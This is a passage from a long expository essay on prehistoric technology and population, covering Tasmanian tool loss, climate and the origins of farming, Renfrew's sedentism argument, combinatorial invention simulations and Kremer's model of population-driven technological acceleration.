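That answer holds only if fishing would have been worth the trouble. Andersson and Read argued that it might not have been, because shellfish and seals already supplied plenty of protein and fish supply no carbohydrate. Britain's first farmers ate no seafood even when they lived by the sea, while their population was apparently growing fast. People can therefore ignore fish for reasons other than forgetting how to catch them.

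The bone points are a more serious problem for Henrich because they were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Vaesen and colleagues note that the Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, and passed down a large body of songs, dances and stories. Henrich's model predicts that an isolated population will lose its hardest skills first, but the Tasmanians lost an easy one and kept several that were much harder.

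A defender could reply that a tool that is easy to make may be used in a difficult craft. If Tasmanians used the points to sew fitted clothing and then forgot how to sew, they would have stopped making the points too. Researchers have suggested that the points were for making clothing, but the points may have become unnecessary when conditions changed. Nothing found so far shows which happened.

The timing also fits Henrich's model poorly. The points disappeared about 4,000 years ago, roughly 240 to 320 generations after the island was cut off. With 800 learners and the harder of the two skills used earlier to illustrate the model, average skill would fall within about five generations by the gap between the expert and a typical learner. For the loss to take hundreds of generations, the population must have been only just below the critical size, or the loss must have had a later cause.

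Tasmania is therefore weak evidence for the population size hypothesis but does not refute it. The Polar Inuit, who lost their kayaks after an epidemic and regained them from migrants, are a much better example.

### Population and climate in one analysis

Climate complicates attempts to link technology to population because it can affect both. *The archaeology of climate change* lists many cases in which a change in climate coincides with an event in human evolution, from a warm period at the time of the first stone tools to a cold spell just before *Homo sapiens* spread widely across Eurasia about 47,000 years ago. But the climate has changed so often that almost any event will fall near some shift. The article therefore calls for models that follow each step from where people could live, to how many there were and how often they met, to what they could learn from one another. The simulation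 of African populations by Padilla-Iglesias and colleagues does part of this by linking climate to population size and contact.

For later periods, archaeologists can also estimate population by counting radiocarbon dates. Each date comes from the remains of something once alive, usually charcoal or bone, and archaeologists assume that larger populations leave more of these remains. The method works back to only about 50,000 years ago, so it can't be used for the first burst of African innovation.

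*A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (Fajardo, Riris and colleagues, 2026) used such dates to test two explanations for new technology in what is now Colombia. One is that environmental stress forces people to invent, and the other is that technology follows growth in the effective population. The climate data came from sediment in two Ecuadorian lakes that preserves a record of El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall across the region.

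They found that human activity began to grow about 13 times faster around 3,575 years ago, with a 95 percent range of 3,811 to 3,329. They then compared this with the earliest evidence for four technologies:

| Technology | Earliest evidence (years ago) | Relative to faster growth |
|---|---|---|
| Plant management | 11,702 | About 8,100 years before |
| Pottery | 6,769 | About 3,200 years before |
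| Metalworking | 3,539 | At about the same time |
| Raised fields | 3,260 | About 300 years after |

After the turning point, activity was 58 percent lower when El Niño was less frequent than usual, 21 percent lower when it was weaker, and slightly higher when it was more frequent. Fajardo and colleagues conclude that climate affected the level of human activity but did not trigger the inventions. They think clusters of new technology appear when an effective population has passed a threshold and conditions are fairly stable.

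The argument against stress as the trigger is reasonable, but there is little evidence for a population threshold. Two of the four technologies arrived thousands of years before population growth sped up, so they did not need a large population. Metalworking falls within the date range for the turning point in growth, so nobody can say which came first. Its earliest date comes from a gold ornament of uncertain origin, and the first securely located evidence is about 1,000 years younger. People in the Andes to the south were working gold before anyone in Colombia, so Colombians may have learned the craft through contact with them.

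Radiocarbon counts have their own biases. If a tenth of all surviving sites disappeared every 1,000 years, a population that never changed would seem to have nearly tripled over 10,000 years. Such steady loss cannot create a sudden turning point, and correcting for it would make the one in Colombia sharper. But archaeologists may date more samples from periods with gold and large earthworks, and people who settle down and burn more wood leave more charcoal per head. The more dated sites a period has, the more likely it also is that one of them contains the earliest example of something. A count of dates can therefore show roughly when activity rose, but not how many people there were or whether each person left the same amount behind.

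Raised fields are the only technology that seems to have come after the population growth, and the cause could easily run both ways. A growing population could have had more need for such fields and more people able to work out how to build them. The fields let people farm flood-prone land more intensively, and the extra food would then have fed dense populations and supported further growth.

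## Farming, permanent settlement and the stable climate after the ice age

Within a few thousand years of the end of the ice age, people in several parts of the world had settled in villages and begun to farm. Cities, metalworking and writing followed in some of these places. The simplest explanation is that farming fed more people, and more people invented more things. Renfrew thought the move to settled life mattered more than the change of diet.

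### Renfrew's answer to the paradox

Renfrew (2001), in *Commodification and Institution in Group-Oriented and Individualizing Societies*, argued that the revolutionary step was sedentism, or living in one place all or most of the year. People who are often on the move own little more than they can carry. Once they settle, they can keep a house, a store of grain and a heavy grinding stone, and they need some understanding of who may use them. Renfrew thought the concept of property grew out of such arrangements long before anyone wrote it into law.

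Renfrew made a similar argument about weight. People could only have thought of a unit of weight after handling objects and noticing that some were heavier than others. Units are also useful only when people have something to weigh, usually for exchange. Once traders agree that a certain amount of gold is worth a certain amount of grain, they can use any gold of good quality, and both gold and grain have become commodities. He therefore expected value, measurement, exchange and commodities to develop together.

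His main example was the cemetery at Varna in Bulgaria, where some people were buried with large quantities of gold and copper in the fifth millennium BC. Copper was hardly more useful than stone until smiths learned to mix it with tin, so the first metalworkers apparently made things for customers who wanted to show off.

Building monuments could also create institutions. Renfrew thought that organising the work helped to form the communities that did it. He estimated that a modest stone tomb in north-western Europe took about 10,000 hours of work, or 50 ten-hour days for 20 people. The larger henges, which are circular earthworks, may have taken a million hours, and Stonehenge tens of millions.

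On Renfrew's account, settled people would be more inventive even if there were no more of them, because they could own, measure and trade things in new ways. This differs from the argument that farming mattered because it raised numbers, which implies that a village of 200 is more inventive than a camp of 25 only because it has more people.

One weakness is that Renfrew measured progress largely by temples, pyramids and cities, which mobile people could hardly have built, so the link between settlement and progress is partly true by definition. Property may also be older than villages. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality* infers that more than 12,000 years ago some foragers stored food, settled for part of the year and held rights over places such as salmon runs. *Why Africa Has No Houses and Other Questions for Deep History* argues that hearths, dwellings and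 stores had changed power relations between men and women well before farming.

### How settlement could speed up invention

The best evidence that settlement affected technology concerns heavy equipment. Clay pots are heavy and break easily, and Renfrew noted that most settled societies made them while few mobile ones did. Ovens for bread and grain led to pottery, and what potters learned about controlling heat later helped smiths work metal. People at Dolní Věstonice, in what is now the Czech Republic, fired clay figurines long before farming, but they may also have been partly settled.

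Stored food can also support people who spend most of their time on one craft. The graves at Varna contain exceptionally long flint blades that only a very skilled knapper could have made. But specialists need enough customers, so their effect on toolkits is hard to separate from that of population size, which was a predictor in the study of 40 food-producing groups.

Whether settlement increased contact is less clear. Villagers see more people each day than they would in a small camp, but they probably travel less. Interviews with the Ache and Hadza suggested that a forager could watch more than 300 men make tools in a lifetime. An isolated village of 200 people would offer fewer teachers.

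A mother who does not have to carry her children between camps can give birth more often. Evidence from European cemeteries suggests that births increased with farming, but the population would have grown only if enough of the extra children survived.

Written records let people learn from someone they have never met, but they cannot have started the acceleration. In western Asia, settled life came at least 5,000 years before writing. Writing may have mattered more once societies were large. Using Seshat, a database of several hundred past societies, Jaeweon Shin and colleagues (2020) found that societies first grew in population and territory, then developed better record-keeping and money, and then grew further. This fits the idea that large societies stall until they can handle more information, though the order alone doesn't prove it. Peter Turchin and colleagues (2018) found in the same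 database that size, government, writing and other features rise together so closely that a single scale captures about three-quarters of the variation, which makes it difficult to isolate the effect of any one feature.

### Why nobody farmed during the ice age

Even if settlement had all these effects, Renfrew's answer doesn't explain why people did not settle earlier. To explain this, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001) argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* that farming was impossible in the last ice age and, in the long run, compulsory afterwards. The Pleistocene is the epoch of the ice ages, and the Holocene is the warm period that began about 11,600 years ago.

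The ice-age climate was dry and extremely changeable. Greenland ice, which can show events lasting little more than a decade, records many abrupt swings between warm and cold. Off the coast of California, water temperatures varied by about 8°C between 60,000 and 18,000 years ago, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. The air also held less of the carbon dioxide that plants need, at about 190 parts per million against 250 at the start of the Holocene.

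Richerson and colleagues think that during the ice age, droughts and floods of a kind that now comes once a century might have come once a decade. Foragers could cope by switching plants. When one species of oak failed in California, for example, people gathered acorns from another. Farmers are much more vulnerable because they depend on a few crops. It also takes many generations to learn to live mainly on plants, since people have to remove toxins, replace the protein they got from meat and reorganise their work. In the ice age, the local vegetation would often have changed before they had learned to do this.

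The Natufians of the eastern Mediterranean had settled in villages and were harvesting wild wheat and barley by about 14,500 years ago. When the cold returned about 12,900 years ago, in a period called the Younger Dryas, they went back to a mobile life. Carbon dioxide kept rising throughout this period, so a shortage of it cannot explain their return to mobile life. The Natufians' successors began to domesticate the same plants once the climate steadied.

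Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether dryness, low carbon dioxide or instability was the main obstacle to farming. Their claim about what farmers would have suffered also assumes that the increase in weather variability at lower latitudes was roughly as large as in Greenland. This assumption is reasonable because records from places as far apart as the Arabian Sea, Italy and Venezuela show related climate swings, but few of these records are detailed enough to show changes from one harvest to the next.

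They also reject the idea that people took up farming because the world had slowly filled up. If a population grows at rate $r$ when food is plentiful, and growth slows as it approaches the number the land can feed, the time it takes to go from a fraction $z_0$ of that number to a fraction $z$ is

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{z(1-z_0)}{z_0(1-z)}$$

A population growing at up to 1 percent a year takes about 920 years to go from 1 percent to 99 percent of the number its land can support. Ten thousand people spreading across a landmass with room for 100 million would reach 99 percent of that limit in about 1,400 years. People would therefore have run short of land many times during the roughly 30,000 years before farming.

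The population size hypothesis needs a reason why populations stayed small for tens of thousands of years. People can multiply quickly when they have enough food, so slow breeding cannot be the reason. Something had to limit the food supply or kill people often enough to keep numbers down, and an unstable climate could have done both.

Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, suggest that the same rapid climate swings favoured people who could learn from one another over competing predators that relied less on learning. If so, the conditions that made farming impossible may have helped the human population to grow from about 50,000 years ago.

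### Testing the argument against the dates

Richerson and colleagues count about ten places where people probably began farming independently, seven of them fairly well understood. Each of those seven had its own crops, and none seems to have had farming neighbours when people there first domesticated plants. The evidence from New Guinea and Amazonia is harder to interpret. These are some of the dates they give, along with places where farming came late or not at all:

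| Region | Earlier steps (years ago) | Farming (years ago) |
|---|---|---|
| Near East | Villages harvesting wild cereals, about 14,500 | Domestication after 11,600, farming villages by 9,000 |
| Northern China | New tools for intensive foraging, about 11,600 | Advanced farming by 8,500 |
| Mexico and Central America | Squash growing by mobile foragers, about 10,000 | Maize and beans, about 6,000 |
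| Eastern North America | Not given | Sunflowers, squash and other local plants, about 6,000 |
| Japan | Settled villages by 11,000 | A few crops after 3,000, imported rice about 2,500 |
| California | Intensive plant gathering, about 4,000 | None before European contact |
| Australia | Intensive plant gathering, about 3,500 | None before European contact |

All seven well-understood cases of farming's beginning fall in the last 11,600 years. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in the past 50,000 years, the chance of this would be about 1 in 28,000.

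The timing of farming in the Americas makes it less likely that a worldwide build-up of know-how produced such a cluster. People reached the Americas perhaps 15,000 years ago and were growing squash about 5,000 years later, while people had lived in Eurasia for tens of thousands of years before anyone there farmed. If each region had needed a long local build-up of people or knowledge of plants, farming should have started much later in the Americas than it did. The first Americans brought a great deal of know-how, though they had to learn about the local plants from scratch.

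Climate explains when farming first became possible better than it explains when farming began in each region. Farming began thousands of years later in eastern North America than in the Near East, even though the climate was stable for most of that time. Local plants, customs and contact with other groups presumably account for much of the difference.

The absence of farming in the previous warm period, which began about 130,000 years ago, is harder to explain. Some records suggest that the period included roughly 10,000 years of stable climate, and carbon dioxide was higher than in the Holocene. Richerson and colleagues answer that the climate may have been less stable than these records indicate, and that people at the time were probably not capable of developing farming. They describe those people as uniformly archaic in behaviour, which is difficult to reconcile with the African evidence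 for early innovation. These people seem more likely to have lacked the accumulated skills for farming than the mental capacity for it. In that case, farming required both a stable climate and a certain level of cumulative culture.

The claim that farming became compulsory depends on competition. Farmers can feed more people from the same land, so they can usually outnumber, buy out or drive off their foraging neighbours. They also hunt the game those neighbours rely on. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* modelled this process in Denmark, Japan and Iberia, and its results suggest that foragers began to suffer when farmers were only about a tenth to a fifth as numerous as they were.

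"Compulsory" is still a strong word for farming, which people in most of western North America and all of Australia avoided for 11,000 years. Some farmers also went back to relying on wild plants. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2022), which reviews *The Dawn of Everything* by the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, repeats their example of the builders of Stonehenge. People in Britain had adopted cereals from the continent but gave them up around 3300 BC and returned to hazelnuts as their staple plant food.

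### Villages and monuments before farms

The Natufian villages, which came before farming, support Renfrew's view that settlement and farming are separate changes. They are also about 3,000 years older than the date he gave for the first settled villages in western Asia. In Mexico and Central America farming came first, and people grew squash for about 4,000 years while remaining fairly mobile, so neither change automatically produces the other.

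Farming developed gradually rather than arriving as a single invention. Graeber and Wengrow write that wheat could have become fully domesticated within 200 years, and perhaps within 30, if people had harvested it the right way. In the Fertile Crescent it took up to 3,000 years, so the people who tended wild cereals there were apparently in no hurry to depend on them.

Monuments could also come before both farming and permanent settlement. People raised the large stones of Göbekli Tepe, in what is now Turkey, around 9000 BC. According to Graeber and Wengrow, activity there peaked between midsummer and autumn, when herds of gazelle arrived, so the site may have been a seasonal meeting place. Cognition and Culture's *Did Settlement Have Cognitive Consequences?* notes that the monument builders of north-western Europe also lived in small, temporary hamlets. These examples weaken the claim that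 settlement came first, but they fit Renfrew's broader idea that building something lasting can change how people organise themselves.

Settled foragers are a cleaner test of the effect of settlement, because they had permanent homes but did not farm. On the Northwest Coast of North America, fishing peoples had hereditary nobles, elaborate art and enormous feasts. Slaves may have made up a quarter of some settlements, and evidence of slavery there goes back to 1850 BC. In Japan, the Jomon people lived in villages and made huge amounts of pottery for more than 8,000 years before rice farming arrived.

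These cases support Renfrew on property and rank, which clearly did not depend on crops. They are also evidence that settlement alone is not enough to cause rapid technological change, because neither people developed cities or writing. Eight thousand years is longer than the time from the first cities in Mesopotamia to the present. Settlement may have made new kinds of technology possible, while farming allowed populations large enough to support them.

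### How fast farmers and foragers multiplied

Early farming populations grew no faster than foragers, according to Zahid, Robinson and Kelly's *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*. If farming mattered because it increased population, the farmers should have grown faster. Using 7,900 radiocarbon dates, the paper estimated that the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado increased by 0.041 percent a year between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, a rate at which a population doubles roughly every 1,700 years. Estimates for European populations that were farming or adopting farming were about the same.

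The result is surprising because other researchers have estimated that farming raised fertility by about two births per woman. Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would produce the growth they observed if death rates were like those of recent foragers. With two more births per woman and the same death rates, a population would grow by about 1.6 percent a year and double every 43 years. So either the increase in births did not last or many more people died young.

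Disease and poor diet could account for some of those deaths. Infections spread more easily in crowded villages. Richerson and colleagues note that a diet heavy in plants can easily lack protein, though they say it is debatable whether farming always made people less healthy.

In *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, however, Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014) found evidence that populations grew faster after farming arrived. They compared the share of young people among the dead, which rises with the birth rate, with counts of radiocarbon dates, and both measures indicated faster growth. In Britain and Ireland, radiocarbon dates also become much more numerous between about 4000 and 3850 BC, just as cereal farming appears.

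The two findings may be compatible. Suppose farming lets a region feed twice as many people, and the population doubles within a century or two before growth returns to its usual rate. Over 5,000 years, that doubling adds only about 0.014 percentage points to the average yearly growth rate. A measure that averages over millennia could miss it, while a study of the first few centuries would find a sharp rise. The comparison is also fair only if both estimates treat lost sites in the same way, because correcting for them lowers estimates of long-term growth (*Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*).

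Population growth could also come before farming. Archaeology Magazine's *Study Suggests Population Growth Spurred Plant Domestication* (2016) reports that the population of eastern North America nearly doubled about 6,900 years ago and kept growing quickly until 5,200 years ago. The study's researchers, Brian Codding and Elic Weitzel, date the first domesticated plants there to about 5,000 years ago. Richerson and colleagues give an earlier date of 6,000 years ago, but that is still after the growth began. Farming may therefore have been partly a response to a larger population, although this evidence is from one region and the population estimates come from counts of radiocarbon dates.

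Farming populations can be larger than foraging populations that grow at the same rate, because farmers can live much more densely. But the foragers of Wyoming and Colorado became nearly 18 times as numerous over 7,000 years without developing anything like the technology of the Near East. They started from very low numbers, so they may still have been too few to develop it.

Richerson, Boyd and Efferson think farming's advantage took a long time to show. Farmers could grow more wheat as they became more skilful, whereas more skilful hunters eventually ran out of prey. But foragers were also learning to use more plants in the early Holocene, which may be why farming and foraging populations grew at similar rates at first. World population began to grow hyperbolically only later, with each doubling taking less time than the last.

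### Gossip, rank and rules

Erik Hoel, the neuroscientist who wrote the Astral Codex Ten review, proposed a social explanation for the long delay, in which small groups were caught in a "gossip trap". A person can keep track of about 150 relationships, a figure known as Dunbar's number. Groups smaller than that don't need chiefs or laws because reputation is enough to keep order. Hoel compared them to a high school, where managing their standing leaves people little energy for anything new, and others pull down anyone who stands out. In larger groups reputation no longer keeps order, so people create formal institutions, which protect unusual people from their neighbours.

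Hoel had some evidence that envy holds people back. The Hadza mock talented hunters, and one anthropologist reported that peasants in Haiti bought several small fields instead of a large one to hide their wealth. Someone who expects ridicule or envy has less reason to try a better method.

There is much less evidence that this stopped invention for tens of thousands of years. People produced bows, eyed needles and cave paintings during that time. Reputation can reward skill as well as punish it, as with the Aka hunters whom younger men sought out as teachers. Foragers also had contacts well beyond 150 people, and anyone tired of gossip could move to another camp. Cognition and Culture observes that leaving is harder in a permanent settlement, so the trap should have been worst in the first small villages, just when change began to speed up. Hoel also does not explain why groups stayed small,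 so the questions about food and climate remain. He admitted to having "spun a yarn" but still believed it.

More ordinary institutions, such as property rules, probably did matter, since a family has little reason to store grain or improve a field if its neighbours can take the harvest. Richerson and Boyd, in *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, describe the rise of large societies as a two-stage process, in which people evolved the capacity for cumulative culture and wider cooperation long before they built complex societies. Richerson, Boyd and Efferson add that a new rule needs enough powerful supporters before a society adopts it. Opinion can shift slowly for generations before the rules suddenly change, so a sudden change in how people lived could have had a gradual cause.

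Explanations can give institutions too much credit, however. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on toys, but nobody there used wheels for transport before Europeans arrived. Renfrew attributed this to an unsuitable social setting, but conceded that there were no oxen or horses to pull a cart.

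## Feedback between population and invention over the long run

Many inventions are worth making only once people have something else they depend on, as a cart depends on an animal to pull it. Technology can therefore stand still for a long time and then change quickly, even if the climate, the human brain and the rules of society stay the same. Over longer periods, technology and population can also drive each other, since better technology feeds more people and more people have more ideas.

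### How one invention leads to many

In *Evolution in leaps*, Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015) simulated a population of fixed size that invents tools in three ways. The first is a "lucky leap", such as the first fishing net, which doesn't depend on what people already know. Each leap makes between one and 20 other tools worth inventing, such as weights to sink the net or a similar net for catching animals on land. People can also combine the new tool with older ones. Leaps are usually at least ten times rarer than the inventions that depend on them.

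In some runs, 100 people each had a 0.2 percent chance of a leap at every step, so leaps occurred about once every five steps. The gaps between them varied, and about one in 20 would be at least three times the average length. Each leap made an average of 10.5 further tools possible. The number of tools therefore stayed flat for a while, rose quickly by about a dozen, and went flat again.

Later bursts are larger because each new leap can be combined with every earlier one. The tenth leap can pair with nine others, and the hundredth with 99. If people can also combine the combinations, the total number of tools grows exponentially.

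Losses can be sudden too. If people forget how to make nets, they also lose the weights and everything else that depended on nets. People who still have nets can quickly reinvent the weights, but reinventing nets takes another lucky leap. Wakano, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2025) found even larger crashes in *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution, the descendant process*, which models learners who pick up everything their teacher knows. The number of traits rises steadily, then collapses to almost nothing at random moments, when every chain of teachers and pupils leading back to the older knowledge has broken.

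A change in the environment can also make many tools useless at once. Kolodny and colleagues point out that this should cause large losses of tools in populations of every size, whereas chance losses should mostly affect small populations. Archaeologists could in principle use this difference to tell the two causes apart.

Some evidence from real inventors suggests that large steps are rare. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) covers 14 years of contests in which programmers could copy and improve one another's entries. Successful small changes outnumbered successful leaps by 16 to one. But the entries became less varied over time as programmers concentrated on refining the best ones, so a leap in these contests did not open up a wide range of new work.

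If the model is roughly right, a burst of new tools is not in itself evidence of a change in the brain or the climate. But the model produces bursts only when dependent inventions follow quickly after a leap. If they come almost as slowly as the leaps, the number of tools grows smoothly. *Game-Changing Innovations*, a 2016 follow-up by the same three researchers, suggests that this process probably explains small, frequent bursts better than major upheavals. It attributes the largest bursts to inventions that change the population, such as by increasing the food supply.

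### Merging two sets of tools

The simulations in *Greater than the sum of its parts?* add contact between populations. Each population invents its own tools, and occasionally someone moves from one to another and brings their old group's core technologies. Suppose two groups have 20 core technologies each, with none in common. Each group can make 190 pairs from its own 20. When the groups meet, they can make another 400 pairs by combining one technology from each group.

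After a single visit, the receiving group quickly makes many new combinations. But it has no more people than before to keep them in use, so the number of tools slowly falls back to its old level. Regular visits keep the number permanently higher. Separation can greatly reduce the number of tools in this model. In one comparison, 50 people in a single population had about 40,000 tools, while 50 people split into two isolated groups of 25 had about 8,000.

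A burst can last if one of the new combinations helps to feed people. Each combination has a small chance of raising the number of people the land supports by 10 to 20 percent. A larger population invents more, forgets less and sends out more migrants, which leads to more combinations and more chances to increase the food supply. In one run this feedback took a population from 25 people to 65, and its number of tools rose rapidly without levelling off.

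The modellers suggest that contact between groups helped to cause the Upper Palaeolithic. People in that period regularly moved materials more than 100 kilometres, which their predecessors had done only sporadically. Archaeologists usually treat this long-distance movement as a result of cultural change, but it could also have been a cause. The ornaments and engravings that appeared in Africa and then vanished could have come from populations too small and scattered to keep making them.

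This is plausible but hard to test. The modellers say that a population increase too small for archaeologists to detect could have transformed technology. If so, hardly any evidence about population could count against the idea. The simulated bursts are also larger than real ones would be, because the simulations treated every possible combination as useful, whereas a fishing net and a drum, for example, have no obvious combined use.

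The feedback may also fail to start. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulated societies that earned resources when their technology matched their needs and goals. The societies also needed resources to change either their technology or their needs and goals. About 98 percent of the runs ended when the society ran out of resources. Even under the most favourable settings, only about 11 percent lasted the full 10,000 generations. The 98 percent figure is a poor guide to how often real societies failed, because it includes many settings in which societies changed almost at random. But successful runs took off at different times, so a long delay before takeoff could be partly due to chance.

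### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, described the feedback between people and technology with two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it reaches the limit of what people can produce. If $A$ is the level of technology, $N$ is the population and the amount of land is fixed, income per person is

$$y = A N^{\alpha - 1}$$

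Here $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, because each extra person on the same land adds less output than the last. When income is above some basic level $\bar y$, people have more surviving children and the population grows. When income is below that level, the population shrinks. It therefore settles at

$$N = \left(\frac{A}{\bar y}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $\alpha$ is two-thirds, the exponent is 3. A 10 percent improvement in technology then supports about 33 percent more people at the same income per person.

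Kremer's second assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. A new idea costs the same to invent whether ten people use it or ten million, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta N$$

where $\delta$ is the research productivity of each person. Since population grows $1/(1-\alpha)$ times as fast as technology, combining the two assumptions gives

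$$\frac{dN}{dt} = kN^2, \qquad k = \frac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$$

The number of people added each year is $kN^2$, where $N$ is the population and $k$ is a constant, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to the population. Under this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, doubling from $N$ to $2N$ takes $1/(2kN)$ years, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

A population growing like this can appear not to grow for a very long time. Suppose the latest doubling took 100 years, the one before it 200, and so on back through ten doublings. The whole sequence takes 102,300 years. The first five doublings take 97 percent of that time, and the last five take only 3,100 years. The population grows 32-fold in each set of five, but on an ordinary graph the first five look flat and the last five look like a sudden change, even though the process is the same throughout.

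The model can't hold forever, because the next doublings would take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the population would become infinite within another century. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind and predicted, presumably as a joke, an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the model against estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990. Each extra billion people went with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, and this simple relationship accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. The table compares some of his figures with the rates that would follow if growth were exactly proportional to population:

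| Period starting | Population (millions) | Estimated growth (% a year) | Growth if proportional (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.002 |
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034 | 0.003 |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069 | 0.004 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 2.3 |

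The model fits well between 1500 and 1900 but very poorly in the early farming period, when the population grew more than ten times as fast as the model implies. This hardly affects the 92 percent figure, because the error is only 0.07 percentage points, which is tiny next to modern growth rates. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about the last few centuries than about the long delay.

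Kremer replied to doubts about the early period by averaging population growth over longer spans. It was less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BC, 0.037 percent from 10,000 BC to AD 1, and 0.073 percent from AD 1 to 1600. Growth clearly sped up long before industrialization, though not in proportion to population size.

### Regions that the rising seas cut off

Kremer's other test doesn't depend on estimates of ancient growth rates. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If these regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. Kremer compared them as they were in about 1500:

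| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering with fewer kinds of tool |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | None, as its people had died out |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If the two were unrelated, the chance of a match would be 1 in 24 for the four inhabited regions, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

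This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only five regions. Larger landmasses also have more species to domesticate and more kinds of climate, so land area could affect technology independently of population. Kremer's description of Tasmania also relied on a list of missing tools that archaeologists have since disputed.

Kremer tried to predict the population densities as well. The model correctly implied that Australia and Tasmania would stay near their starting density, but it put the Americas at 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of his estimate for 1500. To match the Old World, Kremer had to set $k$ about six times higher than the historical data suggested. With that value, the model's Old World population becomes infinite about 70 years after 1500. So close to that point, a small change in the assumptions greatly changes the predicted density, so the ranking of the regions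 is better evidence than the numbers.

### One accelerating curve or several phases

The early population figures are little more than guesses. For 4000 BC, Kremer's main source gives 7 million people, while another source he reprints gives 86.5 million. Kremer argued that random errors like this should hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster, rather than create it. An underestimate of the population at one date makes growth after that date look too fast, so small populations wrongly appear to grow quickly.

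The argument works for random errors, but many series share the same errors. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison's economic data draw heavily on Kremer's main source for the period before 1500. Brad De Long's estimates of world output use Kremer's population series. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds in De Long's data that growth rises roughly in line with the size of the economy, but this finding rests largely on the same evidence as Kremer's.

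Radiocarbon dates offer a more independent check. Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024), in *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, used them to track population in eight regions over the past 15,000 years. In almost every period of expansion, growth sped up as the population rose, then slowed. These periods lasted 365 years on average and occurred among foragers as well as farmers. Lima and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that population and technology drove each other.

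However, their method makes the pattern hard to avoid, because they smoothed the data and then picked out stretches of uninterrupted growth. Any smooth curve that goes from flat to rising and back to flat has a growth rate that rises and then falls, whatever the cause. The waves are also much too short to show whether growth sped up over thousands of years.

Growth may instead have been steady for long periods and occasionally moved to a faster rate. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) found that three such phases, hunting, farming and industry, fit two million years of estimated world output well. Output increased by a factor of a few hundred in each phase, and grew about a hundred times faster than in the phase before.

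Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* also challenged the claim of continuous acceleration. One commenter replied that the debate should not focus on whether the growth rate is exactly proportional to the size of the economy. Growth accelerates towards infinity if the rate is proportional to size raised to any positive power $B$, and Kremer's model is the special case where $B$ is 1. The commenter estimated $B$ at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. Each doubling would then take about 68 percent as long as the previous one, compared with 50 percent in Kremer's model.

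The mathematical point is fair, but an average $B$ above zero doesn't show that growth sped up continuously, because three steady phases, each faster than the last, would also produce one. Kremer's own figures for the farming era fit separate phases rather well. Between 4000 BC and AD 1000, the population rose from 7 million to 265 million, but its growth rate moved between zero and 0.14 percent a year with no clear upward trend.

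There is also evidence of phases in more recent data on productivity, the part of output that extra labour and equipment do not explain. Philippon (2023) concluded in *Additive Growth* that productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

Kremer complained that models with separate phases rarely predict when one phase will end and the next begin. This is a real weakness, but it doesn't make a single curve more accurate. The two views are also partly compatible. If larger populations are more likely to develop something as important as farming or the steam engine, population could explain why the phases became shorter, even if growth within each phase was steady.

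### Why the acceleration ended, and why China was not first

World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s and has fallen since. In Kremer's simple model, it would have kept rising, so he added a more realistic version in which population takes time to respond to income. As technology improves faster, births can no longer keep up and people become richer. Kremer also assumed that beyond a certain income, people have fewer children as they get richer, as has happened in most wealthy countries. In this version, rising incomes rather than hunger slow population growth.

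This explains the change well, but only because Kremer built the fall in births into the model. The fall in births also breaks the feedback, because better technology no longer produces more inventors once it makes people richer instead of more numerous. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* describes the same reversal and notes that the world economy has kept expanding because incomes have risen. Slate Star Codex's *1960* shows that, until that year, the economy's doubling times had been falling on a trend that would have reached zero in the early 21st century.

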